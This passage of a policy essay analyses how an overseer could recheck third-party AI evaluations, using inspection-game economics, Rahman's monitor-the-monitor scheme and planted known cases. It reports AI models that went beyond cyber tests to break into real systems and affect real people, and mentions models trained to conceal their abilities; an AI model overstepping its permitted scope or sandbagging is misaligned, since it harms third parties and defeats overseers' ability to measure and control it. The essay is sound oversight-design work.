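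An overseer that relied on an ordinary customer's contract for access could be barred from retesting. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence forbidding any "test or review". The two sides dropped the clause only in last-minute negotiations. The overseer may also need access to versions that never went on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.

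The overseer needs skilled testers, because weaker ones would tend to get low scores and so clear evaluators that had shirked. It also needs money, since rechecking a tenth of the work of ten evaluators like the one in the running example would cost $6 million a year. Finally, it must be able to impose a penalty, because otherwise no sampling rate will satisfy the deterrence condition.

Some kinds of evaluation may not be ready for an overseer to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature given the state of the science. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A scheme would therefore do better to start with tests that have clear tasks and scores, such as cyber tests.

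### Government institutes and a possible new body

The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, already have much of the skill needed for this checking. In July 2026, they jointly ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 through The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. The model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. But because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single 41-task test, so that estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models.

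Either institute could redo another evaluator's test if it had the model. For closed models, both rely largely on the developer's cooperation. Neither has a published power to fine or disqualify an outside evaluator.

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the models. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines fall on developers, so they would affect an outside evaluator that shirked only indirectly, for instance if a developer worried about being fined over a careless report wrote a penalty into the evaluator's contract.

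Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would oversee evaluators directly. It would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees company auditors. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. In their summary, Brundage and colleagues don't say whether the body would redo any tests. The PCAOB's inspectors mainly review audit firms' working papers.

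| Body | Can it redo an evaluation? | Can it penalise an evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Yes, if it has the model | No published power |
| CAISI (US) | Yes, if it has the model | No published power |
| EU AI Office | Yes, under the AI Act | No, its fines fall on developers |
| Proposed auditor of auditors | Not specified | Yes, by revoking accreditation |

No single body has everything the job requires, so a government institute could do the retesting and pass its findings to an accreditation body, which would hear the evaluator's defence and decide on the penalty. Evaluators might trust this arrangement more, because the people who spent $150,000 on a recheck would not also decide whether they had found a problem.

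Whoever does the retesting will also need secure facilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns 43 test runs in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of them, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. An overseer that repeats such a test with a larger budget gives the model more chances to go beyond it.

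### What outside reviewers did in 2026

Outside scrutiny of AI companies grew quickly in 2026. Most of it consisted of reviewing the developer's evidence, though some reviewers also had their own results.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion in October on whether Anthropic's models might cause harm by acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. They call the review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they re-ran no tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions.

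An earlier METR review shows how a reviewer's own results can affect its verdict. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The claim relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed partly because its own evaluations indicated that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't do such research. This was not re-performance, because METR had not repeated Anthropic's survey.

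Since then, some reviewers have moved into the companies' offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, METR published the results of a high-access study as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. As part of the same study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR says it based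 both pieces on non-public material from Anthropic, not on repeating the company's tests.

OpenAI's programme allows more testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners.

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them.
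- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR test versions of the model saved during training and run its own elicitation experiments.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.
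- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce has the task closest to re-performance, because it will judge the quality of evaluations that somebody else designed. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff can run some of their own tests on the models. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and bars publication of results about models it uses only internally. Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

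All of these reviewers check developers, but the published terms don't commit any of them to redoing a random share of finished evaluations, and none of them can fine anyone. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, that the pilot behind the report "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Still, an outside reviewer can make a company more careful before the review begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

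### Why a successful overseer would stop checking

If the threat of a recheck works, evaluators do their jobs properly and the rechecks find no real problems. In the running example, the overseer would spend $600,000 a year on four rechecks of good work, and about once every five years a recheck would produce a false alarm. If the overseer deterred all careless work, every flag it raised would be a mistake, and its spending would be hard to defend when budgets are tight.

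The overseer also has a reason to skip each individual recheck. The evaluator has already filed the report when the overseer decides whether to recheck it, so the recheck can't change how much effort went into the report. Taken alone, a recheck is worth doing only if it has a fair chance of finding a problem.

Suppose that catching one shirked evaluation is worth $1.5 million to the overseer, because it can withdraw a misleading report before anybody relies on it. Call this benefit V, and let s be the share of evaluations on which the evaluator shirks. A recheck costs k and catches shirking with probability s·d, so it pays for itself when

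s·d·V ≥ k

With k at $150,000 and d at 0.8, checking is worth its cost to the overseer only if s, the evaluator's rate of shirking, is at least 12.5%. Below that, the overseer would rather not check. But once it stops, the evaluator can safely shirk on everything, which makes checking worthwhile again.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, both sides choose at random. The overseer checks 10% of evaluations, the rate at which the risk of an $800,000 penalty offsets the $60,000 saved by shirking. The evaluator shirks on 12.5% of them, which makes the expected benefit of a recheck equal to its cost. Over a year, the evaluator shirks on five of its 40 evaluations, and the overseer catches one about every two and a half years.

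| Change | Share checked | Share shirked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12.5% |
| Penalty doubles to $1.6 million | 5% | 12.5% |
| Cost of a recheck halves to $75,000 | 10% | 6.25% |
| Benefit of a catch doubles to $3 million | 10% | 6.25% |

Doubling the penalty doesn't reduce shirking. It makes the evaluator more cautious, but the overseer responds by checking less, until shirking is as tempting as before. Shirking falls only if the overseer has more reason to check, for example if rechecks take fewer resources.

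Real organisations are unlikely to settle at these exact percentages. They seem more likely to go through cycles in which a scandal leads to more checks, several quiet years follow, and somebody then cuts the budget.

An overseer that could commit to a re-performance rate just above 10% would do much better. It would still spend about $600,000 a year, but the evaluator would have no reason to shirk on any of the 40 evaluations. The overseer would need a way to make the evaluator believe that commitment.

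### Quotas and published counts

A law or founding contract could take the decision about how much to check away from the overseer by fixing the sampling rate and requiring it to redo every report that the public draw selects. A levy of $15,000 on each report would pay for rechecking a tenth of them at $150,000 each, and the income would rise and fall with the number of reports. The rules should also forbid the overseer to spend the money on anything else, since it might otherwise be tempted to divert the money in a quiet year.

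Outsiders then need to see whether the overseer follows the rule. Publishing the number of rechecks helps, but that number varies by chance. With 400 reports and a 10% rate, the expected number of rechecks is 40, with a standard deviation of 6. An overseer that did 35 could plausibly attribute the shortfall to chance, but one that did only 25 would struggle to. If the draw uses a public random number, anyone can work out exactly which reports it selected and ask about any without a published result.

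Some results will have to stay confidential, because a report on how to get a model to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous in itself. The overseer could still publish the date, the tokens used and whether it flagged the evaluation.

A more serious weakness of a quota is that the overseer can meet it with poor work. It can run the model once on default settings, get the same low score as a lazy evaluator, and report that it found no gap. Suppose such rechecks catch only 20% of shirked evaluations and still flag 5% of good ones. Shirking then adds $12,000 to the evaluator's expected penalty but saves it $60,000, so the overseer would complete every recheck it promised without deterring shirking.

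### The restaurant till

A second overseer could catch a lazy one, but then somebody would have to check the second overseer too. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) offers a way to avoid this endless chain.

In Rahman's example, a restaurant owner, Ann, is too busy to count the money in the till each night, so she pays Bob to count it and tell her if it doesn't match the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he can skip the counting and tell her it matches, but if she pays him a bonus for every mismatch he reports, he will invent mismatches.

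Ann solves this by taking some money from the till on a few nights without telling Bob. She pays him on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he can be sure of his wage only by counting.

The payments must be large enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that Bob would need $10 to make up for the effort of counting the till, and that Ann takes money on one night in ten. If Bob earns the same wage for either correct answer, he can always say "no mismatch" and be right nine times out of ten. Counting gets him paid on only one more night in ten, so the wage has to be at least $100 a night to make it worth his effort.

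Rahman's formal version needs a much smaller wage bill, because it pays more for the rarer answer. Each correct answer earns the cost of the effort divided by the probability that it is the right one:

- correctly reporting no mismatch: $10 / 0.9 = $11.11
- correctly reporting a mismatch: $10 / 0.1 = $100

If Bob counts, he earns $20 on average, or $10 after subtracting $10 for his effort. If he doesn't count, he earns $10 on average whichever answer he gives. He is therefore equally well off either way, and a slightly higher payment would make him prefer counting.

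If Ann took money on only one night in a hundred, Bob's average pay would still be $20, but the reward for spotting a mismatch would rise to $1,000. Rahman acknowledges that very rare tests need very large payments, and that there may be a practical limit to their size.

Collusion is the other main limit. In Rahman's formal example, a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday, and the owner occasionally tells Friday in secret to shirk. If Friday tells Robinson about the instruction, Robinson can collect his pay without watching. Rahman points out that keeping quiet is also an equilibrium, but the contract doesn't stop them from talking.

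The chain of monitors can end with Ann because she sets the tests and already knows the answers. It doesn't matter if Bob finds a quicker way to count, as long as it catches Ann's tests as reliably as the slow way. If her tests look just like real mismatches, the quicker way will catch the real ones too.

Tests like Ann's are common. Rahman mentions that managers of American airport inspectors superimpose images of bombs on the inspectors' X-ray screens, and that investigators from the Government Accountability Office smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to see whether border patrols would notice.

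### Planting known cases

The same idea can be used on both evaluators and overseers.

The overseer tests an evaluator by sending it a model whose ability the overseer already knows, presented as an ordinary job. The best choice is a model that scores badly in a quick test but well with standard effort, perhaps because it needs good tools or tens of millions of tokens. A model trained to conceal its ability would be less suitable, because diligent evaluators would often miss that ability too, as the testers did in Taylor and colleagues' exercise.

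Suppose preparing a planted model costs $200,000 and the overseer can use it on five evaluators. Each test then costs $40,000 for the model plus the normal fee of $104,000. The total is $144,000, about the same as a recheck.

| | Re-performance | Planted model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per check | $150,000 | $144,000 |
| Detection probability | 0.8 | perhaps 0.95 |
| False alarm rate | 0.05 | perhaps 0.02 |
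| Penalty needed if 5% of jobs are checked | $1.6 million | $1.3 million |
| Can it correct a real report? | Yes | No |

Detection is more likely because the overseer never plants a weak model, so a low-effort test can't get the right score by luck. But catching an evaluator this way gives no direct information about the models it tested for real clients, whereas a recheck may reveal that one of them is dangerous.

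The main difficulty with planted jobs is making them realistic. An evaluator could recognise a known model with a test that takes little effort, like Miao and colleagues'. The planted model therefore has to be a version the evaluator has never seen, and the overseer needs a developer to supply it and keep the secret. The job also needs a believable client, contract and deadline. Once a few evaluators have shared what they noticed, they may learn to recognise planted jobs and work hard only on those. Re-performance avoids this problem because the evaluator is doing a real job, which the overseer selects for checking only afterwards.

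To test the overseer, somebody secretly tells an evaluator to do a poor job on a model whose real ability is known, much as the owner tells Friday to shirk. If the overseer's team rechecks the report and finds no gap, the team probably did not try very hard.

Suppose an overseer does 40 rechecks a year, and four of them are of poor evaluations planted to test the recheck team. A diligent team catches each planted case with probability 0.8, and a lazy team with probability 0.2. If catching fewer than two of the four triggers an investigation, a lazy team has an 82% chance of being investigated each year and a diligent team has a 3% chance. Each planted case costs $40,000 for the poor evaluation and $150,000 for the recheck. All four cost $760,000 a year, about an eighth of what the 40 rechecks cost.

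The planted cases should include some good evaluations too, or the overseer could pass by claiming to find a gap every time. Somebody also has to make sure that no developer releases a model based on a deliberately bad report. Using models that developers have already withdrawn would be safest.

The overseer can't run these tests on itself, so a separate body has to plan them. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office would be a natural choice, given its history of testing other agencies. A public draw that selects only one report in ten would usually miss a planted one. The office that manages the draw could instead be told about the planted cases and mix them with the real ones before passing the models to the testing teams. This would test the teams but not the office, since the office would know which cases were planted.

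It is also unclear what penalty a lazy overseer should face. If cutting corners saves $100,000 per recheck and a tenth of the rechecks are planted, the penalty for missing a planted one would have to be about $1.7 million to deter it. Fining a government institute that much would only move public money around. A private contractor that did the testing for the institute would take the fine, or the loss of its contract, more seriously.

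### Friends, funders and bounties

An overseer that works hard may still go easy on people it knows. Few people have the skill to test advanced models, and many of them have worked together. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw, and ties to the company that would probably disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The same concern would apply to an overseer whose staff had friends among the evaluators.

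Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. The same rules could apply to moves between evaluators and the overseer, but a long cooling-off period would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. The overseer could instead keep staff off cases involving evaluators they used to work for, and ask a foreign institute to redo a few of the overseer's own rechecks.

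AISI and CAISI could check each other's work. Each also runs its own evaluations, and an overseer should not be the only one to check its own work. When they test a model jointly, as they did with Kimi K3, they pool their skills but lose the chance of an independent second result. For rechecks, it would be better for one to run the test and the other to repeat it without seeing the score. They would still share some blind spots if they used the same software and methods.

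Shared funders are harder to avoid. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so there is money for this kind of work. But if the same donors supported both an overseer and the evaluators it checks, the overseer would know that a finding of shirking would reflect badly on the donors' choices. A levy on every report, paid regardless of what the rechecks find, would make the overseer less dependent on any one donor.

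Rewarding the overseer for finding gaps creates the opposite problem. A larger reward for each catch reduces shirking in the inspection game, but the overseer would also collect it on false alarms. Suppose the overseer keeps the $800,000 fines. If it flags gaps above 10 points, rechecking a diligent evaluation brings in $40,000 on average and costs $150,000. If it lowers the threshold to 5 points, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20% and the average income rises to $160,000. The overseer could then profit from rechecking evaluators that never shirk.

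It would be safer to send the fines to the treasury and let a separate body set the threshold. Any bonus for the overseer should depend on the planted cases, where somebody already knows the right answer and a false accusation counts as a mistake.
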